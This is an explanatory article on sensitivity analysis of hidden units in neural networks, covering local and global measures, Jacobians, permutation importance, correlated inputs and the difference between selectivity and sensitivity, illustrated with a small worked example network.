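# Sensitivity analysis of hidden units in neural networks: from input to activation to output

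## What is sensitivity analysis, and what are hidden units?

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how a model's output depends on its inputs. Engineers, statisticians and environmental scientists use it to find out which of a model's many inputs matter for its output. A neural network is also a model. For example, its input might be an image and its output a score for "cat". Between input and output, the network computes many intermediate quantities, called hidden units. Sensitivity analysis of hidden units examines which inputs change each unit's value and how changing that value affects the output.

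### Factors and outputs

Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues, in *The Future of Sensitivity Analysis*, define the field broadly, as the study of how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. Saltelli, Ratto and colleagues (2008), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis. The Primer*, define it more narrowly, as dividing the uncertainty in a model's output among the sources of uncertainty in its input. The narrow definition suits a flood model whose builders do not know the true roughness of the riverbed. It suits a neural network less obviously, because the brightness of a pixel in a given photograph is known. But brightness varies from one photograph to the next, and the same mathematics works if "uncertainty" is taken to mean variation over a collection of inputs.

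A factor is an input quantity that the analyst varies. Razavi and colleagues include a model's parameters, its starting conditions and even the choice between different ways of building it. The list is open-ended because the analyst chooses what to vary, but Saltelli and colleagues point out that the analyst learns nothing about whatever stays fixed. In their example, a modeller who doesn't vary the number of grid points in a simulation may discover only afterwards that it had a dramatic effect on the result.

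For a network that reads images, the factors could be single pixels, or something larger such as the position of a road in the scene. For a network that reads text they could be tokens, the words and fragments of words that make up its input. An analyst who varies pixels one at a time gets an answer about pixels, which may be of little help to someone who wanted to know about roads. (Machine-learning papers often call an input variable a "feature". Researchers who study the insides of networks use that word for something else, a pattern that a network has learned, so "factor" is the safer term for an input.)

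The analyst also chooses the output. It can be any function of what the model produces, such as its error against a set of measurements, and it does not have to be the last number in the computation. Applying sensitivity analysis to hidden units depends on being able to choose an earlier value.

### Local and global sensitivity

Local sensitivity is the effect of a small change at one particular input. The usual measure is a derivative, which is the change in the output divided by a small change in one factor, with the other factors held fixed. Global sensitivity is the effect of a factor over a distribution of inputs, with all the factors varying together.

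Local and global analyses can disagree completely. Take y = x², with x between −1 and 1. The derivative is zero at x = 0, so x appears to have no effect in a local analysis at that point, even though y depends only on x. Saltelli and colleagues' main objection to derivatives is that they are informative only at the point where the analyst computes them. This hardly matters for a linear model, because its slope is the same everywhere.

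Derivatives can mislead even in a linear model, though, as an example from the same book shows. The output is the sum of four independent factors, each multiplied by 2, with standard deviations of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The derivative of the output with respect to every factor is 2, so a local analysis ranks them equally. But the factors contribute 4, 16, 36 and 64 to the output's variance (its average squared distance from its mean), which totals 120. The last factor therefore accounts for 53% of the variance and the first for about 3%. Both results are correct, but they differ because the derivative doesn't take into account how much each factor varies.

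Local analysis takes little computation, and it is still the right tool for explaining a single case, such as why the network gave a particular score to a particular photograph. Global analysis needs many more runs of the model and a distribution that somebody has to choose. Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) note in *Position Paper* that local sensitivity has a single definition while global sensitivity has many, and the methods differ a good deal in approach.

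### Ranking factors and discarding them

A factor can be important in more than one sense, and different sensitivity measures tend to rank factors differently. Saltelli and colleagues therefore advise analysts to define importance before they compute anything. Two of the definitions they propose come up constantly.

Factor prioritization is the search for the most important factor. Suppose each factor has a true but unknown value, and the analyst can measure only one of them. The most important factor is the one whose measurement would, on average, reduce the variance of the output the most. Factor fixing is the search for factors that can be set to any value in their range without noticeably changing the output. Analysts use it to simplify a model.

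It is tempting to think that a single list serves both purposes, with the important factors at the top and the ignorable ones at the bottom. It doesn't. Let y = w × z, where z is either −1 or 1 with equal odds and w lies anywhere between 0 and 2. Measuring w removes, on average, none of the variance in y: sometimes w turns out small and y varies less than expected, sometimes it turns out large and y varies more, and the two cancel. So w comes last in the ranking. Yet the analyst cannot fix w at a convenient value. At w = 0 the output never moves at all, and at w = 2 it jumps between −2 and 2. The factor w acts only in combination with z, and an analyst who discarded it for its low rank would ruin the model. Saltelli and colleagues work through a larger version with four such products, in which the fourth weight explains nothing by itself but has a part in 58% of the output's variance. (Sobol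 indices, which divide the variance among factors and their combinations, keep these two figures apart.)

Experience across many fields suggests that a few factors usually produce nearly all the variation in a given model output. Razavi and colleagues call this the "sparsity of factors" principle and label it a heuristic.

### Where the field came from

Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues (2024), in *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis*, suggest 1905 as a starting date, when the statistician Karl Pearson proposed a measure of association for two variables whose relationship is not linear. The more important precursor is the design of experiments, which Ronald Fisher formalized in the 1920s and 1930s. It is a set of methods for deciding which conditions to vary in a field trial or a laboratory, and in what combinations, to learn the most from a limited number of runs when runs are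 expensive and their results are noisy.

Computers changed the conditions for sensitivity analysis. A computer experiment has no noise in the ordinary sense, because the same inputs give the same result every time. In the 1970s, the chemist Robert Cukier and his co-workers developed a method of oscillating each factor in a computer model at its own frequency and then looking for those frequencies in the output. In the 1980s, as computers got faster, researchers began running models on thousands of random input settings. In 1993, the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol' published the division of output variance that is now named after him, and by the end of the decade a community had formed around the global approach. However, Tarantola and colleagues report that local methods still dominate in practically all disciplines.

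Machine learning developed largely separately from this work. Scholbeck and colleagues argue that most methods for explaining machine-learning models are forms of sensitivity analysis with different names, and that the two fields have sometimes invented the same method independently. One example they give is the partial dependence plot, a popular chart introduced in 2001 that shows how a model's average prediction changes with one input. It relies on splitting a function into simpler parts, an idea that dates back to a 1948 statistics paper.

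### Hidden units

In a feedforward network, information travels in one direction. In the standard description, given by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, input units form the bottom layer and output units the top layer, with any number of layers in between. Each unit receives numbers only from lower layers and sends its own number only to higher ones. Running the network on an input is called a forward pass, and the computer does it one layer at a time, from bottom to top.

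Hidden units are the units in a network that belong to neither the input nor the output. In *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors* (Rumelhart, 1986), they come to represent important features of the task as the network learns. Training doesn't specify what each unit should represent, so people have to study the units afterwards to find out. A hidden unit is classically a single artificial neuron, but the term also covers other internal quantities that an analyst picks out for study, such as a channel (the grid of numbers that one filter produces in an image network) or a learned pattern spread over many neurons.

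Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, adds a constant, and passes the result through a fixed function called the activation function. For a network with a single input x, the University of Wisconsin–Madison's lecture slides *Shallow Neural Networks* (2024) write this as h = a[θ0 + θ1x], where a is the activation function and the θs are numbers that the network learns in training. The value of h on a given input is the unit's activation on that input, which is different from the activation function, since the function stays the same for every input.

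Rumelhart and colleagues mostly used the logistic function, a smooth S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A simpler choice is max(0, z), which returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. *On Rectified Linear Units For Speech Processing* reports that speech recognition networks trained faster and made fewer word errors when this function replaced the logistic one. The function needs some bend in it. Without one, the hidden layer would only compute a weighted sum of weighted sums, which is itself a weighted sum that a direct connection from input to output could compute.

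A small network from Rumelhart and colleagues shows what a hidden unit can do. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and its output should be 1 only when exactly one input is 1. No network without hidden units can do this. This one has a single hidden unit, which adds the two inputs and switches on if the total exceeds 1.5. The output unit also adds the two inputs, subtracts 2 if the hidden unit is on, and switches on if the result exceeds 0.5. When one input is 1, the hidden unit stays off and the output unit receives 1, so the output unit switches on. When both inputs are 1, the hidden unit switches on and the output unit receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the output unit stays off.

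The hidden unit here is the output of a very small model whose factors are the two inputs. For the layer above, it is also, in its inventors' words, "simply another input unit".

### Two relations

Sensitivity analysts have long worked with systems that have this shape. Scholbeck and colleagues describe the simplest of them, in which one model feeds another:

φ1(z1) = q1

φ2(q1) = q2

The first model, φ1, turns the input z1 into an intermediate result q1. The second model, φ2, takes q1 as its input and produces the final output q2. In climate science, for example, a conventional climate model needs carbon dioxide data as an input, whereas an earth system model starts from human emissions and calculates carbon dioxide as an intermediate result. Scholbeck and colleagues divide the machine-learning process into stages in the same way, from the training settings through the trained model to the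 explanation of that model. One can also divide the trained network itself at a hidden unit.

The cut leaves two relations to study. The input-to-activation relation, which concerns φ1, is how a unit's activation changes when factors change. The activation-to-output relation, which concerns φ2, is how the network's output changes when the analyst changes the unit's activation. To study the first, the analyst alters the input and records the activation. To study the second, the analyst overwrites the activation partway through the forward pass and runs the rest of the pass from there.

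Both experiments are easy to do on paper for the two-input network above. The hidden unit turns on only when both inputs are on. If we force it off in that case, the output unit receives 2 instead of 0 and gives the wrong answer. So the hidden unit detects when both inputs are on and keeps the output off, which explains fairly completely how the network solves its task. But the result of the second experiment depends on the input. When both inputs are off, forcing the hidden unit on changes nothing, because the output is already off. The distinction between local and global therefore applies to each of the two relations.

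This network also departs from the simple chain of φ1 and φ2, because its inputs reach the output directly as well as through the hidden unit. Larger networks depart from it further, since the second model receives many hidden units at once and all of them depend on the same input. A network with several outputs also has several second relations. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison slides, two outputs use the same four hidden units with different weights, so a unit could matter a great deal to one output and hardly at all to the other. Saltelli and colleagues warn about this kind of piecewise analysis, because an analyst who studies one compartment of a model at a time can dismiss a factor that matters in combination with factors in another compartment.

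### The example network

A network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output is small enough to check by hand and already has most of these complications:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)

y = h1 − h2

The factors, x1 and x2, are independent, and each is uniform on [−1, 1], meaning that every value in that range is equally likely. The hidden units are h1 and h2, and the output is y.

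For the input x = (1, 0.5), the sum x1 + x2 is 1.5, which is positive, so h1 = 1.5. The difference x1 − x2 is 0.5, also positive, so h2 = 0.5. The output is y = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. In the two-stage system, the first model maps the input (1, 0.5) to the hidden activations (1.5, 0.5), and the second model maps those activations to the output 1.

Across the other inputs, h1 is zero on the half where x1 + x2 is negative and rises as high as 2 on the rest. The output ranges from −2 at x = (1, −1) to 2 at x = (1, 1). A local question about this network can be answered at a single point, such as (1, 0.5), but the answer to a global question depends on the distribution of inputs. That distribution is uniform here, and the same three formulas could give different answers with another one.

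## What has to change when the model under study is a neural network?

Sensitivity analysis was developed on models with a few named inputs. In *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, Francom and Nachtsheim (2025) demonstrate the standard methods on a model of how much stress a material bears under strain. The model has ten parameters, each with a known plausible range. Five of them constrain one another, so they pick ranges in which every combination is valid. They also fix the temperature, strain and strain rate. This leaves ten independent factors and one output, and one parameter alone explains about 70% of the variance.

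Nearly every part of this setup has to change for a neural network. In *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, Miao and Matveev (2025) first applied the classical analysis to a diabetes classifier with eight clinical factors, such as age and glucose level. Their next network classifies images of 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 3,072 factors. They judged the same analysis practically impossible for this network because of the computation required, and changed one pixel at a time instead.

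Knowing the range of each input doesn't help much either. Every pixel has an exact minimum and maximum, but almost all combinations of pixel values within that range look like random noise. Tokens have no range, because there is nothing halfway between "cat" and "sofa".

The number of outputs also grows, from one stress value to thousands of hidden units, each of which could be the output of its own analysis. *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) examined a small language model with six layers of 3,072 neurons, or 18,432 in total, which is still too many to describe by hand. The paper's automated method took about 48 hours on one graphics processor to describe them all, or roughly nine seconds per neuron.

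Networks have two compensating advantages. The first is that their derivatives can be computed exactly. Modellers in other fields often estimate a derivative by changing a factor slightly and measuring the effect, but the result depends on the size of the change. Razavi and colleagues write that this dependence can be profound and that analysts generally overlook it. A network doesn't require such estimates because it consists of simple functions whose slopes are known. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025) describes a method that runs the network once on the chosen input, records the slope of every activation function at that point, and multiplies those slopes by the weights, layer by layer.

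The other is access, since the analyst can read or overwrite any internal value. The owner of a climate model could in principle do the same, but the model's internal quantities are spread across different pieces of code and obey different equations. In a network they are all entries in arrays, so one short program can access them all.

### Choosing what to vary

Raw pixels are the obvious factors for an image network because they are its input. They suit derivatives, since brightness can change slightly. But the result is a map of thousands of small effects, hardly any of which means anything to a person on its own.

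Text needs an extra step because tokens can't change smoothly. A language model first converts each token into a long list of numbers, its embedding, and these numbers can. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, describe an early procedure that takes the derivative of the output with respect to each number in a token's embedding, then adds up the derivatives to give the token one score. But a slightly altered embedding generally doesn't correspond to any token, so the derivative describes a change that real text wouldn't produce. In their tests, this plain derivative method did much worse than the other explanation methods.

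Replacing whole tokens avoids the problem, but then the analyst has to choose a replacement. Foote and colleagues use two kinds. To find out whether a neuron's activation depends on a given token, they swap it for a padding token, which is meaningless filler, and record how far the activation falls. To find out which other tokens would also activate the neuron, they have a second language model propose likely substitutes and keep the ones that preserve more than half of the activation. One neuron was active on the word "except" only when one of certain other words came before it, and the padding test alone could not have produced the list of those words.

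With images, the analyst can also alter the whole picture in a controlled way, for instance by rotating, darkening or shifting it sideways. If a computer draws the scene, the position of a road can be a factor. This brings back most of the classical setup. The factors are few and meaningful, and the analyst picks their ranges and sets their values independently. But this approach can't reveal the effect of something that nobody thought to vary.

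People usually want to know about human concepts, such as whether a text is a harmful request, but these are the hardest factors to vary. The analyst can't adjust a concept directly and has to collect or write examples with and without it. The two sets will also differ in other ways, perhaps in length or tone, and any difference in a unit's activation could come from those.

### Factors that depend on each other

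The inputs to a neural network are often correlated. Neighboring pixels tend to have similar brightness, and a word narrows down which words can follow it. Razavi and colleagues report that nearly all applications of sensitivity analysis assume uncorrelated inputs, and that ignoring correlation can bias the results or even make them false.

The reason is easiest to see with permutation importance, a popular measure. The analyst shuffles one factor's values among the examples, leaves everything else unchanged, and records how much worse the model's predictions get. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out that when medical records include both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give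 the example of retired children. The model still produces predictions for these people, but nothing in its training data bears on what those predictions should be.

If x1 and x2 are always equal in the data, then x1 − x2 is always 0 and hidden unit h2 in the example network never activates. Shuffling x2 makes x1 larger than x2 in half of the new inputs. h2 activates on those inputs, and its average activation rises from 0 to 1/3. The analyst would conclude that h2 depends strongly on x2, which is true of the formula, but h2 is 0 on all of the actual data.

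The problem is worse at the output. Because h2 is zero on every example in the data, replacing y = h1 − h2 with y = h1 + 5h2 doesn't change the output on any of them, and ordinary training would leave the weight on h2 at its initial value. The data therefore give no reason to prefer either network. But at x = (0.5, −0.5), h1 is 0 and h2 is 1, so the original network outputs −1 and the altered one outputs 5.

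Hooker and Mentch found the same thing in trained networks. They trained 100 networks, each with 20 hidden units, on data in which the output was x1 plus a little noise, and x2 had no influence but was strongly correlated with x1. The networks' predictions varied much more in regions away from the data, where x1 is high and x2 is low or the reverse, and shuffling moves many of the test points into those regions. In a larger simulation with ten factors, two correlated factors ranked above three others with the same true effect, and often above one whose effect was 20% larger. A linear model fitted to the same data ranked them correctly, because a linear model extrapolates well when the true relationship is linear.

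Similar trouble arises with images and text. According to *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025), the usual ways of removing part of an image, such as deleting or blurring pixels, often push it outside the training distribution. For text, Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing tokens: substituting a special mask token, setting the embedding to zeros, deleting the token, making the attention mechanism skip it, and averaging over plausible replacements. They removed the same random tokens with each method and measured how much accuracy the classifiers lost. The mask token and the attention method caused the smallest losses. Zeros were up to 10 points worse than the mask token on one task, and averaging over plausible replacements was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

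That last result is odd, because plausible words should make the most natural sentences. A likely explanation is that a plausible word also carries meaning. If "good" fills the gap in "a ___ film", the classifier gets new evidence about the film. So accuracy is only a rough guide to how unnatural an input is.

Scholbeck and colleagues concede some merit in the view that unrealistic inputs don't matter when the goal is to understand the network rather than the world, since a prediction for a pregnant man is still an accurate record of what the model computes. Such predictions are also relevant to anyone worried about deliberate attacks, because an attacker needn't use natural inputs. Hase and colleagues argue, however, that people expect an explanation to reflect what the network learned. In their example, a classifier has learned the sentiment of single words, and an analyst explains one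 of its decisions by replacing the word with the mask token, which never appeared in training. The explanation then compares the original prediction with one that comes largely from the random starting weights and the designers' settings. They propose including such inputs in training, which lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average and made the classifiers up to 22.9 points more robust to missing tokens. But this produces a different network, so it doesn't help explain one that already exists.

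Alternatively, the analyst can vary each factor only in ways that the other factors allow. Borgonovo and colleagues rescale the data to a bell curve, predict a factor from the others, and shuffle only the part that the prediction misses. They prove that the new points follow the original distribution if a fairly simple model describes how the factors depend on one another. Photographs are unlikely to satisfy that condition, so the analyst would need a second network to generate realistic changes to them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that somebody then has to verify that network too.

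Realistic variation also measures something different, as *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) notes about these schemes in general. In the earlier data, x1 always equals x2, so neither can realistically change alone. Both factors therefore score zero, although y depends on nothing else. Hooker and Mentch observed a milder version in their simulations, where correlated factors lost importance because each could stand in for the other. The most reliable check they know of is to remove or shuffle such factors together and then retrain the model. For an existing image network, the practical counterpart is to change a whole region or object at once.

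Derivatives mostly avoid the problem, because a tiny step from a real input stays close to real inputs. But they can miss large effects. Hooker and Mentch describe a model that jumps at a threshold where there are no data. Its slope is near zero at every real input, even though its predictions differ greatly on either side of the threshold.

### Sensitivity and selectivity

An analyst can avoid unrealistic inputs by running the network on ordinary data, without changing either, and recording when each unit is active. A unit that is more active for some kinds of input than for others is selective. Researchers sometimes also call selectivity "sensitivity", which causes confusion because selectivity is an association, not the effect of a change.

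Sim (2016), in *Sensitivity-Characterised Activity Neurogram (SCAN) for Visualising and Understanding the Inner Workings*, uses the two words as synonyms. He studied a speech recognition network with seven hidden layers of 2,048 units each, trained on about 15 hours of speech in various noise conditions. A hidden unit counts as sensitive to a speech sound if it is more likely to be active when that sound occurs. For a unit and a sound s, the measure is

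a(s) = (sum of the unit's activation over all moments when s occurs) / (sum of its activation over all moments)

There are 40 sounds, including silence, and a unit's 40 shares add up to 1. As written, the formula favors common sounds. If silence filled a fifth of the recordings, a unit whose activation never changed would get a share of 0.2 for silence, eight times what an even split would give it. (Sim reports many units with perfectly even shares, which would be hard to get from the formula as printed, so he may have corrected for this in practice.)

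Sim then condensed the 40 shares into a single number, the normalized entropy, which is 0 if all of a unit's activation falls on one sound and 1 if it is spread evenly. He treated units near 1 as insensitive and deleted them, starting with the highest. The network could lose up to 40% of its hidden units without a severe drop in accuracy, and up to 60% if he retrained it afterwards. These results don't show that entropy is a good way to find expendable units, because a network with 14,336 hidden units might also survive losing many at random.

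A unit can be selective for something that has no effect on it. Suppose the example network has a third input, x3, which is 1 when x1 is positive and 0 otherwise, and all the weights on x3 are zero. The average of h1 is 7/12 when x3 is 1 and 1/12 when x3 is 0. Both values of x3 are equally common, so Sim's measure gives shares of 7/8 and 1/8, and h1 looks highly sensitive to x3. But changing x3 while holding x1 and x2 fixed doesn't change h1. Similarly, a unit in a real network could be active on most photographs of cows because it responds to the grass they tend to stand on.

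The opposite case is a unit that compares two switches, each equally likely to be on or off. Its activation is 1 when they match and 0 when they don't. A unit with one hidden layer below it can compute this. The average activation is 1/2 whether the first switch is on or off, so the shares are even, the entropy is 1, and the unit ranks first for deletion. Yet flipping the switch always changes the activation, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

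A unit's selectivity is also weak evidence of what it does to the output. In the image classifiers of *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), a unit's selectivity for a class was a poor guide to how much removing the unit harmed the network. In networks trained on one standard set of images, removing more selective units tended to do less harm, with a rank correlation of −0.43, mostly because of the early layers. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) disputes the conclusion that selective units are a distraction. Removing a single unit often greatly reduced accuracy on a few classes while hardly affecting overall accuracy, and selectivity predicted the damage to those classes reasonably well. The two findings are compatible because the first concerns overall accuracy and the second accuracy on individual classes. However, *Selectivity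 considered harmful* (2020) notes in a summary of this research that the harmed class is not always the one the unit was selective for.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) uses the word "sensitivity" in a third sense. It studies features, which are patterns that a separate model, a sparse autoencoder, extracts from a language model's activations. Tian, Tian and Hu collect 15 texts on which a feature is active, have another language model write ten similar ones, and define sensitivity as the fraction of the new texts on which the feature is also active. Of 1,347 features that an automated test rated as easy to interpret, 82 scored 0.5 or less, and 23 of those scored 0.2 or less. Human judges compared 62 of the new texts on which the feature was inactive with the originals and called 79% of them indistinguishable, against 83% for genuine examples, so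 the low scores weren't caused by flaws in the new texts.

This sense of "sensitivity" is closer to the medical one, in which a sensitive test misses few cases. It is nearly the reverse of the sense used in classical sensitivity analysis, because the wording varies while the meaning stays the same, and a feature scores high if it stays active when the wording changes.

### Is interpretation a form of sensitivity analysis?

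Scholbeck and colleagues divide machine learning into stages, each of which is a function. They argue that interpretation methods should be treated as sensitivity analysis because every such method shows how some output depends on some input. If so, a method built for one stage should also work for the others, and for models outside machine learning, such as a model of a river.

The best support for this is the number of methods that appear in both sensitivity analysis and machine learning. When engineers tune the settings of a learning algorithm, some move from one configuration to another by changing one setting at a time and recording the performance. They call this ablation analysis (it doesn't involve removing hidden units), and Scholbeck and colleagues find it strikingly similar to the older one-factor-at-a-time methods in sensitivity analysis. Sensitivity analysts have measured the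 importance of groups of inputs for decades, while machine-learning researchers started doing so only recently. Work on Shapley values, a game-theory scheme for dividing a total fairly among players, has advanced in both fields.

Permutation importance, introduced in 2001, more exactly matches a measure that sensitivity analysts had introduced in the 1990s, the total index. In its unscaled form, the total index is the variance that would remain, on average, if every factor but one were known. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that permutation importance is exactly twice this quantity if the factors are independent, the model predicts perfectly and the error is squared. Real models don't predict perfectly, but the two measures clearly share the same basic idea.

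How much the argument establishes depends on the definition of sensitivity analysis. Interpretation methods fit the broad definition almost automatically, but a map of derivatives for one photograph falls outside the narrow one because it doesn't divide up any variance. The practical advice holds under either definition. Scholbeck and colleagues point out that machine learning has no agreed definition of a factor's true importance, and that scores from different methods often can't be compared. Sensitivity analysts define importance first, and they commonly use a method that needs little computation to screen out minor factors before studying the rest.

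It barely covers hidden units. It treats the trained model as a single stage and has only one short passage on networks, including a sentence noting that researchers remove parts of them to see how performance changes. Climate modellers know before they begin that their intermediate quantity is carbon dioxide, but an analyst who divides the trained model at a hidden unit has no name for what the unit represents. Many researchers try to find one by collecting the inputs on which the unit is most active. This method studies the unit's selectivity, but doesn't show how its activation would change if any of those inputs changed.

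## How far does a small change in the input move a hidden unit?

The direct way to find how a unit's activation would change is to take its derivative with respect to each factor, written ∂h1/∂x1 for h1 and x1. In the example network, x1 + x2 is well above zero at the input (1, 0.5), so h1 equals x1 + x2 there and at nearby inputs. Raising either factor by 0.01 raises h1 by 0.01, so both derivatives are 1. Near this input, h2 equals x1 − x2, so its derivatives are 1 and −1.

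The Jacobian of a layer is the table of all these derivatives at one input, with a row for each unit and a column for each factor:

| | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | 1 |
| h2 | 1 | −1 |

Each row shows which factors move a given unit, and each column shows which units a given factor moves. For example, raising x2 slightly raises h1 and lowers h2 by the same amount.

### Computing the Jacobian

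The analyst can calculate the derivatives in this table exactly from the network's weights and the slopes of its activation functions, without changing any inputs. *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2020) presents a software package that multiplies the weights and slopes layer by layer and adds the results wherever several paths lead to the same unit.

The multiplication can start from either end. Suppose another unit, k = max(0, h1 + 2h2), takes the two hidden units' activations as its inputs. At the network input (1, 0.5), its activation is 1.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.5.

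A backward pass starts at k with the number 1 and works down. The slope of k is 1, so h1 and h2 receive their weights, 1 and 2. The slopes of h1 and h2 are also 1. The derivative of k with respect to x1 is therefore 3, the sum of 1 from h1 and 2 from h2. The derivative with respect to x2 is −1, the sum of 1 from h1 and −2 from h2. A single backward pass would give all the derivatives of k even if there were a million factors.

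A forward pass starts from a direction in the input, which specifies how fast each factor changes. If x1 and x2 rise at the same rate, h1 and k rise at twice that rate and h2 doesn't change. A single forward pass gives the effect of one direction on every unit in the network. A direction can involve many pixels. If the factor is the position of a road, the direction is the rate at which each pixel changes as the road begins to shift.

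Whether forward or backward passes take less computation depends on the numbers of factors and units. For one unit in a network with 3,072 color values as factors, one backward pass gives the same derivatives as 3,072 forward passes. Forward passes take less computation for the network in Hazarika, Li and colleagues (2019), *NNVA*, which imitates a yeast cell simulation that takes hours to run. Its 35 biological parameters feed a first hidden layer of 1,024 units, so computing the 35,840 entries of that layer's Jacobian would take 35 forward passes or 1,024 backward passes.

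Pizarroso and colleagues took derivatives of the network's outputs and listed hidden neurons among their plans. Version 1.1.3 of *NeuralSens*, published in May 2024 (Portela González, Muñoz San Roque and Pizarroso Gonzalo, 2024), lets users choose the layers where the derivatives start and end, according to its manual page, R Documentation's *SensAnalysisMLP*. Users can therefore stop at a hidden layer to get its Jacobian. They can also start at a hidden layer and end at the output to see how the output changes with the hidden units.

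### Units that are off or saturated

At the input (−1, 0.5), x1 + x2 is −0.5, so h1 is off. A tiny change in x1 or x2 leaves h1 at zero, so both derivatives are 0. Yet raising x1 from −1 to 0 lifts h1 to 0.5. The unit starts to respond when x1 passes −0.5, but the derivative at x1 = −1 would be 0 however far away that threshold was. h2 is also off at this input, so the whole Jacobian is zero, as it is for a quarter of all inputs to the example network.

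The derivative can also overestimate the change. At (1, 0.5) it predicts that lowering x1 by 2 will lower h1 by 2, but h1 starts at 1.5 and can't fall below zero.

h1 has no single derivative exactly at its threshold, where x1 + x2 = 0. Its slope is 1 on one side and 0 on the other, so the software has to pick one, and NeuralSens uses 0. In the earlier dataset where x1 always equals x2, h2 is exactly at its threshold on every example, so NeuralSens would report zero derivatives throughout, even though the slightest increase in x1 alone would turn h2 on.

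Units with the S-shaped logistic function are never completely off, but they saturate, meaning their activation barely changes once it is close to 0 or 1. The slope of the logistic function is h(1 − h), where h is the activation. It is 0.25 when h is 0.5 and about 0.01 when h is 0.99. Suppose one factor adds 4.6 to a unit's weighted sum and nothing else adds anything, so the activation is 0.99. Going by the derivative, removing that factor should lower the activation by about 0.05, but it actually lowers it by 0.49, to 0.5. A unit can therefore have a derivative close to zero with respect to the factor that turned it on.

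### Summaries over a dataset

A Jacobian describes one input, so analysts usually compute it for every example in a dataset and then summarize each entry. If s1, …, sN are the values of one derivative on N examples, NeuralSens reports three numbers:

mean = (s1 + … + sN) / N

standard deviation = the typical distance of the values from their mean

root mean square = √((s1² + … + sN²) / N)

In the example network, ∂h1/∂x1 is 1 on half of the inputs and 0 on the other half. Its mean is 0.5 (a value it never takes), its standard deviation is 0.5 and its root mean square is about 0.71. These three statistics are the same for ∂h1/∂x2. They are also the same for ∂h2/∂x2, which is either −1 or 0, except that its mean is −0.5.

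The mean derivative can understate an input's effect when positive and negative values cancel. Pizarroso and colleagues trained a network to predict Madrid's daily electricity demand. Warmer weather raises demand in summer, because people use air conditioning, and lowers it in winter, because they need less heating. The summer and winter derivatives partly cancel in the yearly average, which makes temperature seem to matter less than it does.

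This is why they read the mean together with the standard deviation. If both are near zero, they conclude that the input has no effect. If only the standard deviation is near zero, the effect is linear, and if the standard deviation is clearly above zero, it is non-linear. They tested this on data where the output was X1² − 0.5X2 plus a little noise, and a third input, X3, was irrelevant. The trained network's derivatives gave the correct reading for all three inputs, with a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 2 for X1, a mean near −0.5 and a standard deviation near 0 for X2, and both near 0 for X3.

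However, the standard deviation doesn't show why a derivative varies. If a unit computes x1 × x2, its derivative with respect to x1 is x2, which has a standard deviation of about 0.58 in the example network's input distribution. The rule would label the effect of x1 non-linear, although the activation is a straight line in x1 for any fixed x2. The derivative varies because the slope of that line depends on x2.

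The root mean square ignores signs, so nothing cancels, but it can bury an effect that occurs only in a small region. Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2023), in *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks*, demonstrate this with the formula

Y = X1² + 2X2 + 0.1 ∛X3

The cube root is nearly flat except close to zero, where it becomes extremely steep. On 50,000 random samples, the root mean square derivative, permutation importance and a measure based on Shapley values all gave X3 almost no importance. A more general measure raises the absolute derivatives to a power α, averages them, and takes the α-th root. With α = 1 this is the average absolute derivative, with α = 2 it is the root mean square, and as α grows it approaches the largest absolute derivative in the data. For ∂h1/∂x1, it is 0.5 at α = 1 and 0.71 at α = 2, and it approaches 1 as α grows. For X3,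 it rises rapidly once α passes 4, which reveals the steep region.

But the steep region in this example hardly matters. According to the formula, the slope for X3 exceeds the slope for X2 only when X3 is within about 0.002 of zero, and crossing that interval changes Y by less than 0.03, so the low rating was reasonable. High values of α are more useful when a factor matters only while another factor is in a particular state, because the slope can then stay high over a wide range.

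All these summaries also depend on the units of measurement. An effect per degree Celsius is 1.8 times as large as the same effect per degree Fahrenheit, so factors need comparable scales before we rank them. For the yeast network, biologists set a range for each of the 35 parameters and rescaled it to run from −1 to 1.

The summaries for a hidden unit describe it in one trained network, and training the network again could produce a different set of units. Exchanging h1 and h2 in the example network, along with their weights, leaves every prediction unchanged, but the first unit's mean derivative with respect to x2 goes from 0.5 to −0.5. Summaries for the output can be more stable. The NeuralSens study trained 50 networks at each of three sizes on the same data, from different starting weights, and the output summaries hardly varied as long as the networks had enough neurons to predict well.

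### Does a derivative explain an activation?

Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, object that a derivative explains how a function varies, not its value. In their example, a network detects cars, and each pixel's score is the squared derivative of the network's output with respect to that pixel. High scores mark the pixels that would make the image more or less of a car if they changed, whereas people usually want to know what makes it a car.

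The same objection applies to hidden units. The example network has the same Jacobian at (1, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.05), but h1 falls from 1.5 to 0.15. The derivatives of h1 with respect to x1 and x2 are also equal, although at (1, 0.5) x1 contributes 1 of the 1.5 and x2 contributes 0.5.

Derivatives are still suitable for finding what would move the unit, which is the usual question in sensitivity analysis. But large derivatives at a few pixels don't establish that those pixels are the reason the unit is active. Several other methods can explain the unit's value, and each has drawbacks.

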